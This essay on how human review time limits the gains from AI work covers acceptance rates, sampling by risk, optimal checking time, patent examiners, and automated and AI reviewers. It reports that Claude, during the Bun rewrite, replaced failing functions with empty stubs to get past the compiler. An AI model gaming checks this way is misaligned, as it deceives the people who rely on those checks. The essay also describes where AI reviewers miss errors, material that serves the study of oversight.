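According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard has one figure for wins and another for wins and ties combined. The combined figure is the better stand-in for acceptance, because an expert would presumably use a draft that is as good as a professional's. The best model in the 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues presented the work at a conference in 2026, the top model in their updated results reached roughly 74 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists 84.9 percent for GPT‑5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

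Most later models are harder to compare with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch announcement, switched to a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, does not report GDPval results. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models with Elo ratings, which score them by which other models they beat, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, against 1600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work in about 82 percent of pairings. That percentage cannot be used as w in the formula because it compares two AI models, and an expert might accept most drafts from both of them or very few.

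The Remote Labor Index is closer to what the formula needs. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good as the human professional's. At its introduction in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

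The table applies GDPval's times to these rates and ignores the time the model takes.

| Model and test | Acceptance rate | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Remote Labor Index | 21% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Best model in the updated GDPval results | 74% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5, GDPval | 84.9% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| An AI that never fails | 100% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

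The two rows for the Remote Labor Index assume that freelance projects take as long to check, relative to the work, as GDPval's tasks, which may well be wrong. A client who knows the real ratio can compare it directly with the score, because Fable 5.2 saves time as long as checking takes less than 41.3 percent of the unaided hours. If checking took 10 percent, repeated tries would give a speedup of 4.1 with Fable 5.2, and even Opus 5.5 would roughly double the client's speed. The increase in score from 21 to 41 percent matters most for projects whose review ratio falls between those numbers, because Opus 5.5 would lose time on them and Fable 5.2 would save it.

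Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested current models on its own staff's work, with less encouraging results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the AI to the standards they expect of colleagues. In an earlier attempt by Epoch researcher Anson Ho, the AI had failed every task. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average on the group's grading rubric. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two strongest available, met the standard for an employee.

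A rubric score of 65 percent means that a typical draft met about two thirds of the requirements. It is not an acceptance rate, because drafts could score that high even if none was good enough to use. If an employee had to rework every draft, the AI's value would depend on how much of each draft was worth keeping. Suppose review takes 27 percent of the time the task would take without AI, as on GDPval, and finishing the missing third of the requirements takes another 35 percent. The employee then works about 1.6 times as fast as without AI. If the employee has to start over after the review, that falls to about 0.8 times. The rubric score could be the same in both cases, so a firm running a similar test should also record how long its staff took to bring each draft up to standard.

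Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the gap between Epoch AI's results and the GDPval scores. GDPval supplies the context in the request, while the models Epoch AI used had to gather it themselves, as its staff do. A firm whose requests depend on knowledge that nobody has written down should expect acceptance rates closer to what Epoch AI saw than to 84.9 percent.

Even at the GDPval acceptance rate, better models bring the speedup closer to its ceiling of 1/r but do not raise that ceiling if review time stays the same. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the acceptance rate more than doubled, though part of the rise may come from counting ties, and the speedup with repeated tries went from 1.39 to about 3.1. Better drafts could increase it by only about another 18 percent. The 109-minute review time came from grading 2025 drafts, and a newer model's drafts might take more or less time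 to check, which would change the ceiling. If the experts could check the same GPT-5.5 drafts in half the time, the speedup would be 6.3.

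## Deciding which outputs to check and for how long

If people read only a fraction f of the AI's outputs, the average review time per item falls to f × R and the review ceiling rises from 1/r to

1 / (f × r)

At GDPval's review ratio of 0.27, checking one draft in ten instead of every draft raises the maximum speedup from 3.7 to 37. Nobody is likely to get close to 37, because other human work would then take more time than review. An expert who takes half an hour to write each brief and reviews a tenth of the drafts spends an average of about 41 minutes per item, a speedup of just under 10. Without any review, the time spent writing briefs would still limit the speedup to 13.5.

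When reviewers check fewer outputs, they miss more bad ones. GPT-5.5's failure rate on GDPval is about 15 percent. At that rate, a reviewer who checks ten drafts chosen at random from a hundred lets 13 or 14 bad ones go out.

Reviewing a draft is worthwhile if it saves more repair time than the review takes. Suppose an error in a market report takes 4 hours to repair if the reviewer finds it but 100 hours once a client has relied on it. Each error caught saves 96 hours. If reading a draft takes 10 hours and one draft in five has an error, review saves an average of 19 hours of repair time per draft. If one in fifty has an error, it saves about 2. The break-even error rate is 10/96, or 10.4 percent.

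The break-even rate doesn't depend on f. If all the drafts are equally risky and there are enough reviewers, the firm should read either all of them or none, since reading half gives half the gain or half the loss. Partial review makes more sense when the firm can tell risky drafts from safe ones. Reading a small random sample is also useful for estimating how often the AI makes mistakes.

### Sorting by risk

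*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's developers submitted 51 percent more code changes per month than a year earlier, while the share reviewed within a day fell. Meta uses a machine-learning model to score each change by how likely it is to cause an incident in production. In one example of the performance it is tuned for, the model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A random sample would have to include 60 percent of all changes to contain as many, and at GDPval's review ratio the ceiling would then be 6.2 instead of 37. Even with the model, the other 40 percent of harmful changes would go unreviewed.

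Meta's RADAR system uses the score to pick out changes that need no human review. An automated source of changes qualifies only after 60 days without an incident and with few reversals. Each of its changes must then score as low-risk, and an AI reviewer must be confident that it is safe. The default cut-off for human-written changes admits only the safest 5 percent, while the cut-off for the most trusted automated sources admits the safest half. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

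These comparisons are weak evidence of what human review would have added, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment was not random. A better test would be to send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the incident rates.

Skipping low-risk changes may also save a smaller share of review time than their share of all changes. If the safest half of the changes took a fifth of the review hours, skipping them would raise the ceiling by a factor of 1.25 instead of 2. A team should therefore measure f as a share of review hours, not of items.

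### How long to check each output

A reviewer also has to decide when to stop reading. Lijo models checking as a search, with a formula from naval search theory of the 1940s. He assumes that a draft contains at most one defect that matters. If κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

When κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63 percent of defects in the first 5 minutes, 86 percent within 10 and 95 percent within 15. The reviewer finds fewer new defects in each extra minute than in the one before.

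Let q be the share of drafts with a defect, c the minutes that an escaped defect costs later, and d the minutes needed to repair a defect that the reviewer catches. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still has an undiscovered defect is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute finds that defect with a probability of about 1/κ and saves c − d minutes when it does. The extra minute is worth spending until the remaining chance of a defect falls to

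q† = κ / (c − d)

In Lijo's example κ is 5, c is 600 and d is 10, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If the AI makes errors less often than that, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. If it makes them more often, the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q†)

The table applies these formulas to Lijo's example. The last two columns are for a reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does.

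| AI's true error rate | Checking time, correct belief | Defects that escape | Checking time, over-trusting | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | none | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, a reviewer who knows its error rate spends less time checking, but the finished work does not get more accurate because the reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk of error. Cutting the AI's error rate from 30 to 3 percent saves 11.5 minutes, as does any other tenfold cut that leaves the rate above this threshold. Clients see fewer errors only when the AI's error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer no longer checks the work.

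This affects the review ceiling, which treats R as fixed. For a task that takes 90 minutes by hand, checking time alone would limit the speedup to a factor of 5 when the AI errs 30 percent of the time and 14 when it errs 3 percent of the time. A forecast that holds review hours constant while the AI improves will be too pessimistic if reviewers spend less time checking as errors become rarer. They can do so only if they know the error rate for the kind of task they are reviewing.

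Making drafts easier to check saves time and reduces errors. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42 percent, and the share of defects that escape also halves. At an error rate of 30 percent, the best checking time falls from 17.8 minutes to 10.7.

The constant escape rate depends on the search formula. When Lijo simulated other detection curves, the escape rate drifted and checking time no longer followed the logarithm. Results also change a little if the reviewer stops at the first defect. In that case, 0.60 percent of drafts go out with a defect when the AI errs 30 percent of the time, and 0.84 percent when it errs 2 percent of the time. The formula also implies that a patient reviewer eventually finds everything, but some errors, such as a false assumption that the reviewer shares, will survive any amount of reading. An AI that makes fewer of those errors would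 improve the finished work.

In the first two rows of the table, the over-trusting reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft. After counting the extra defects that escape, though, that reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per draft compared with one who knew the true error rate. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, and thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does, loses only 7 minutes per draft.

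### How many clean drafts justify stopping

To stop checking safely, a team needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold q†. If the rate were exactly q†, the chance of k clean drafts in a row would be (1 − q†)^k. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 percent, which requires about 3/q† clean drafts in a row, or 352 in Lijo's example.

If the audits find one defect, the number required rises to about 560. An AI that is good enough can also fail. With a true error rate of 0.4 percent, less than half the threshold, it would get through 352 audits without a defect only about a quarter of the time.

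The audits also use review hours, and each takes longer than an ordinary check. A reviewer who knows that the AI errs 1 percent of the time should spend less than a minute on each draft. A check that short finds only 15 percent of defects, so a clean result is very weak evidence. A 15-minute audit finds 95 percent, and 352 such audits take 88 hours.

The market report has a break-even error rate of 10.4 percent, so the firm needs 28 clean reports, or 280 hours of review, which one full-time reviewer could do in seven weeks. If an escaped error lost the client 1,000 hours instead of 100, the break-even rate would fall to about 1 percent and the firm would need 297 clean reports. Three full-time reviewers would need almost six months to check them, and the ceiling would stay at 4 until they finished. If the firm switched AI models during that time, the count would start again. When errors are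 serious and each item takes hours to check, a team may never collect enough evidence to stop.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs, each giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. These nine figures came from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data ended. Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error.

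In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30 percent) had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it caught all 12. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 wrong figures, so 22.5 percent of all drafts got through with an error. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of lost time later.

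Every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so errors got through because the reviewer didn't look up such a line. A warning didn't help much. When Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, 7 of the 12 errors still got through. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

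In a separate test with true error rates, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96 percent of reviews, and switched to checking everything between stated error rates of 2 and 5 percent. The reviewer checked more at higher error rates, as Lijo's formula predicts, but the formula's smooth increase appeared only in the average over many reviews.

None of this is direct evidence about people. The 3 percent error rate was below the break-even rate of 4.5 percent, so an AI that followed its instructions would skip the check. Few human reviewers have a list of prices to calculate from, and they might check out of habit or skip a check because of a deadline, whatever the error rate. Each review also ran in a separate session, so the AI could not become suspicious after finding errors in several drafts, as a person might. The study used one reviewer model and planted errors. Without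 planted errors, Haiku made no mistakes in 140 briefs, about twice the 67 clean audits needed to justify skipping review at these prices.

An older experiment with people is consistent with over-trust but does not establish it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that they had chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting averaged 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth it only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. He notes that the consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences for them.

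### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office has a much longer record of what people do when their review time shrinks. It sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts that allowance by 10 to 15 percent. For AI inventions, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014, working paper). The published version, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), follows individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications within each technical group more or less at random, so an examiner's cases should not get easier to approve after a promotion.

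As the time allotted to each application fell by about half, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman also found that promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. Showing that an invention is obvious takes a lot of time because examiners must piece together several earlier documents. The patents they granted were less likely to have a counterpart that the European and Japanese patent offices had approved. Those offices spend more on each application, so the drop suggests that some of the additional US patents were mistakes.

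Growing experience does not explain why grant rates rose at promotion, because they eventually fell the longer an examiner stayed at the same grade. Pay is also an unlikely explanation, because examiners get raises within a grade without having their hours cut. Supervision loosens at the last two promotions, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where supervision did not change. The study has no direct measure of which patents were invalid, and it assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

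Patent examiners erred toward granting because US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no reason to reject it has to grant it. Many other kinds of review work the same way in practice. For example, a code reviewer who finds no problem approves the change. In such a system, halving the review hours per item would in theory double the ceiling on accepted output, but part of the apparent gain would be work that a longer review would have rejected.

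The costs of too little review fall largely on other people. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that giving patent examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

### Whether people should read all AI-written code

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, the author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, wrote that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied on tests and other automated checks instead. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, notes that Martin has since retreated from part of this approach. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then conceded that reading code had never caught every defect. A fair comparison sets the defects in unread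 code against those that already got through when people wrote and reviewed everything. Lijo proposes having an independent auditor inspect finished work from both processes without knowing which process produced it.

Brian Houck, of the developer-research company DX, argues that human review should stay because catching defects was never its main purpose. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14 percent of review comments concerned defects. Review also teaches developers how the rest of the system works, shows juniors how experienced colleagues think, and helps a team feel responsible for code that one member wrote. A company that automates review because software finds bugs just as well loses these benefits without noticing. InfoQ (2026) calls the result cognitive debt, an erosion of the team's shared understanding of its system.

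Houck praises RADAR for reserving human attention for the changes that need it. He also blames much of the review burden on habits that teams could fix, such as submitting changes that are too large or unexplained. In a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers, only 26 percent said they always wrote a detailed description of a change. Houck's own research found that developers would ideally spend about 7 percent of their time on review. That is less than 3 hours of a 40-hour week, under half of what the median developer in the Newman survey reported.

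Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, replied to Houck a month later in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. She agrees that teams need the benefits he lists but thinks reviewing finished code is a poor way to get them. In her view, teams should consider alternatives before building one of them, and juniors learn more from working beside an experienced engineer than from reading the completed solution. She would move these conversations into design sessions and pair programming, and automate the routine checks.

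People would then review only the exceptions. Laycock's examples include fundamental architecture changes, code that crosses a sensitive security boundary, unfamiliar parts of a critical system, and anything the team feels unsure about. She shares Houck's worry that people will understand their software less and less, but doubts that compulsory review prevents it. "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs," she writes (a diff is the set of lines a change adds or removes).

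Both accept that low-risk changes can go through without a human reader. They disagree about the large middle group, and about whether teams that stop reviewing it will do the design work that is supposed to replace review. Laycock's proposal moves human hours from review to specification, where they still count toward the limit. Pair programming also uses two people's time, so the proposal saves hours only if many changes share the same design work. If four people spend two hours on a design that covers 40 changes, each change takes 12 minutes of human time. If every change had its own design session, each would take 8 hours, which is probably slower than reading the code.

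Adams and colleagues studied how much developers at Meta learn from review and judged that RADAR's trade-off is currently favorable, because the changes it handles differ from those people usually review. They warn that this could change as automation expands. In *Fragments* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler agrees that review is about steering the code and helping people communicate. The discussion he responds to also includes the point that software can run without errors and still be the wrong thing to build, a kind of failure that an incident count like Meta's would not include.

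In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani argues that the depth of review should depend on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will be in use and how many people have to understand it. A developer with no users can leave most of the checking to software, but a team that handles payments cannot. He thinks people should sample and audit the rest instead of reading every line. He also cites data from Faros AI, an analytics company that sells tools in this market, which found that merges with no review rose by 31 percent as teams moved from low to high AI use. If the figure is right, many teams are already reviewing a smaller share of their changes without having decided to, and without choosing which changes go unread.

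### Work that a person has to check

Some organizations can lower f only so far. RADAR never approves code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting, so people review those changes however safe they look. If work like this accounts for a fifth of a firm's review hours, the ceiling at GDPval's review ratio is at most 18.5, even if people review nothing else.

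Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and to be able to detect and deal with anomalies. This does not necessarily mean reading every output. Patent examination, court cases and scientific peer review leave less room for checking only some outputs, because someone has to decide each submission and answer for the decision. Naito argues that these institutions cannot meet their responsibility by saying that an AI did the checking.

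Naito expects that when submissions exceed what reviewers can read, the required review will become a formality in which a person approves work that nobody has examined. Peer review in computer science already shows signs of this. He cites estimates that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. By another estimate, about one in twenty papers accepted by two major conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

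Naito argues that nominal review can be harmful even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, because in work where errors can do severe damage, the number of serious failures matters more than the rate. If an AI halves the error rate but the number of unread submissions triples, 50% more errors get through.

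## Replacing human review hours with tests, proofs and AI reviewers

A firm can also cut review hours by having machines do part of the checking. The economist Li Gan models this in *Execution and Evaluation*. Let m be the share of checking that machines can do at any volume. If people have to do the rest, then

share of outputs checked = m + (1 − m) × (reviewer hours available / reviewer hours needed)

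In the earlier illustration, where m is 0.2 and people can cover half of the rest, 60 percent of the work is checked. If the AI then doubles its output, the same reviewers cover only a quarter of the human part, and the share checked falls to 40 percent. When m is 0.9 and reviewers again start by covering half of the rest, doubling the output lowers the share only from 95 to 92.5 percent. When m is 1, all the work is checked at any volume.

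A firm that insists on a full check of every output needs (1 − m) × R human hours for each one, so the review ceiling becomes

1 / ((1 − m) × r)

The table applies this to GDPval's review ratio of 0.27. The last column adds half an hour of human time for writing each brief.

| Share of checking done by machine | Ceiling from review alone | Ceiling with a half-hour brief |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
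| 20% | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 37 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 371 | 13.0 |
| 100% | none | 13.5 |

Automating half the checking only doubles the amount of AI work that the same human review hours can cover. The very large gains come from automating the last tenth of the checking, and by then other human work has become the limit.

Gan assumes that people will always do some of the checking, because somebody has to certify the work and answer for it. He has little data on the model's central prediction, that machine checks can absorb extra volume. At ICLR, the machine-learning conference, papers have received about four reviews each since 2021, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. He expected no difference between papers built on proofs and papers built on benchmarks, because people read both kinds, and he found none. The formula also counts an output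 as checked however many errors the machine misses, so the value of m depends on how good the machine's checks are.

### A rewrite with a million existing checks

Jarred Sumner had unusually good conditions for automated checking when he moved Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and that they translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. The change added 1,009,272 lines and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

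Sumner could not have read the whole change in eleven days, or 264 hours, because he would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour without sleeping. If a careful reviewer can read 500 lines an hour, one reading would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand, which is roughly 6,000 hours. If someone had to read every line, the speedup could not have exceeded 3, even if the AI had written the code instantly. Since he spent at most 264 hours before merging the code, the speedup up to that point was more than 20. That figure leaves out the repairs and checks that followed, and it compares the rewrite with a manual project that he says the team would never have started.

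Machines could do most of the checking because the old program already defined what the new one had to do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the team could run them on both versions. On Linux they made 1.39 million checks. The new code had to pass the whole suite on six platforms, and nobody deleted or skipped a test. The Rust compiler also catches many of the kinds of memory errors that the Zig version had. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it would fail.

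Sumner spent much of his own effort making sure that these checks worked. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and later read it over himself. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs to satisfy the compiler. He then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. Before merging, he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. He also read a lot of the new code next to the old, though he doesn't say how much.

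By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked before the rewrite and then broke, that neither the tests nor the AI reviewers had caught. In one case, the new code set the limit on stored file names far too low, and large projects crashed. A comment in the code still marked the number as a temporary placeholder, so a person reading that line would probably have caught the mistake. Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. But the 19 include only the regressions that somebody noticed in less than two months.

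A project without such tests would have to write them first. Writing the 60,624 tests that ran on Linux would take about 5,000 hours at five minutes each, and the speedup would fall to about 1.1x. Bun's team already had the tests and can reuse them for the next large change.

### A proof that took longer to check than to find

In mathematics, a computer can check some statements with certainty, but people may still spend a long time checking the rest. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, used GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to settle a question open since 2012 about AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak prediction rules into a strong one. AdaBoost gives each training example a weight and adjusts the weights after every round. The question was whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Wang proved that they do not always do so, using a counterexample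 with 2,500 training examples and eight rules.

A program checks 16 statements that the proof relies on, using exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. One check follows the first 140 rounds of the algorithm. A second program, written in different software, rechecks the main inequalities to guard against bugs in the first. Both programs follow the same mathematical specification, so neither would catch a mistake in it. Wang therefore lists each statement beside the step of the proof that uses it, so that a reader can confirm that the program checks what the proof needs. Somebody still has to read the rest of the argument, which is ordinary mathematics.

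GPT-5.4 Pro ran for about 64 hours, spending 19 on exploration and failed attempts, 33 on building and refining the counterexample, and 12.5 on verification. Working with the models took about two weeks. Verifying the result took more than a month, mainly because the models' write-up had gaps and ambiguities. Wang does not give the human hours, but the project lasted at least six weeks. An instant AI would have saved two of those weeks, making the project at most 1.5 times as fast. The problem had been open for 14 years, so the gain over working without AI was much larger, though it can't be measured.

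Later models made the proof easier to check. In follow-up conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped cut the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions that needed checking. Better models may therefore work faster and produce work that takes less time to verify.

A proof assistant such as Lean would automate more of the review than Wang's programs did, because it checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. The original 2012 question concerned sets of rules that include the exact opposite of every rule, a case Wang covers in a separate corollary and not in the main theorem. A computer could have certified the main theorem while the original question remained unanswered.

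### What happens when reviewers use AI

Most work comes with neither a test suite nor a theorem, so many teams have turned to AI reviewers. Newman and colleagues asked about AI review in their survey, which ran in July and August 2026, and in interviews with 24 developers, most of whom had very heavy review loads. Of those surveyed, 82 percent had used AI to review code. 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 percent said it had made them worse, while 68 percent said it had made them faster and 11 percent said slower.

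In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up. None of the four measures tested, including how often people used AI for review and how often they saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed, was associated with less difficulty. Developers who had used AI for review at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. The interviews suggest that the heavy workload came before the AI use. One developer built his own review agent after realizing that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. The survey can't show how much harder these people would have found the work without AI.

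Faster reviews don't let reviewers catch up if the work grows more quickly. At Meta, developers were submitting 51 percent more changes than a year earlier, and the number of lines in each change submitted by a person had roughly doubled, as Adams and colleagues report. If both figures apply to the same changes, reviewers would have had to read about three times as many lines in the same hours to keep up.

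AI reviewers also create work for developers. Among developers in the Newman survey who had come across AI comments on a change, 89 percent had checked whether the comments were valid, and 56 percent had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. The most common use of AI in review, at 79 percent, was to help the reviewer understand the change. Only 23 percent had let an AI post its comments automatically. Most of these developers were still reading the code themselves with AI's help, so AI had not eliminated the hours people spend on review.

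### How many errors AI reviewers find

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper Google model was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The study has a single author, and stronger models have come out since.

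Gains of this size can determine whether a person needs to read a draft. In the earlier example, human review of a market report was worthwhile only if more than 10.4 percent of drafts had an error. Suppose one AI draft in five has an error, and the firm corrects every error that the AI reviewers find. Two reviews by the same model would leave errors in 11.5 percent of drafts, so a person should still read them. The mixed pair would leave errors in 8.7 percent, so the firm would do better to send the drafts out without human review. If an escaped error caused a loss of 1,000 hours instead of 100, the AI reviewers would have to find 95 percent of the errors, leaving them in about 1 percent of drafts, before the firm could skip human review.

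An AI reviewer that can edit the work may also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer that could not run the code then read each solution and submitted a final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
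|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

Review improved the weaker model's solutions but either didn't help the stronger model's or made them worse. No author-reviewer pair beat Claude writing alone, which cost about half as much per problem as having Claude review GPT-5.5's solutions. A team could therefore gain as much from switching to a stronger model as from adding a reviewer. With access to the hidden tests used to score the solutions, the reviewers could also have discarded any edit that broke working code.

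AI reviewers also tend to look for different problems than people do. *PROBE* (2026) tested ten models on finding bugs, and the best coding agent found 20.8 percent of the bugs that a project's maintainers had fixed. A panel of AI models judged that most of the other problems the agents reported were real bugs too. These were often local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some inputs or errors in the parts of the software that other programs use. An agent like this adds to what a human reviewer finds but would miss most of the bugs the maintainers cared about.

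### Errors that AI authors and AI reviewers share

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether. It concedes that a model may overlook the errors it tends to make. Its main safeguard against missed defects is to have several agents, possibly based on different models, review each change and to approve only what they all accept. How well this works depends on how often the agents miss the same defects.

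Models are especially likely to miss their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. This is a reason to use different models for writing and reviewing, even if the reviewer is no stronger than the writer.

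Different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies label how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges carries as much information as this number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the formula's limit is 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. Requiring every reviewer to approve would have let these errors through. Most of these models are now old, and labeling sentences is quite different from reviewing code or reports.

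Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap about as much as older judges' errors do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges based on different companies' leading models had an error correlation of 0.42. By Kohli's formula, no number of such judges could be worth more than 2.4 independent ones. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent but did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

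*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers some evidence that a second AI reviewer from another company would catch many of the errors the first one misses. Three leading models checked AI agents' work against lists of requirements, and on average their errors overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of all their errors that two judges have in common, two judges who each err on a fifth of the items would overlap by 11 percent by chance alone, so the models' errors were fairly independent. The overlap seems to depend on the task, so a team should measure it on its own work before relying on a panel of AI reviewers.

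A team should measure the share of errors its tests and AI reviewers catch again whenever it changes the model that writes the drafts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but a team that assumes its checks still catch the same share will underestimate how many get through.

### How much human time this saves

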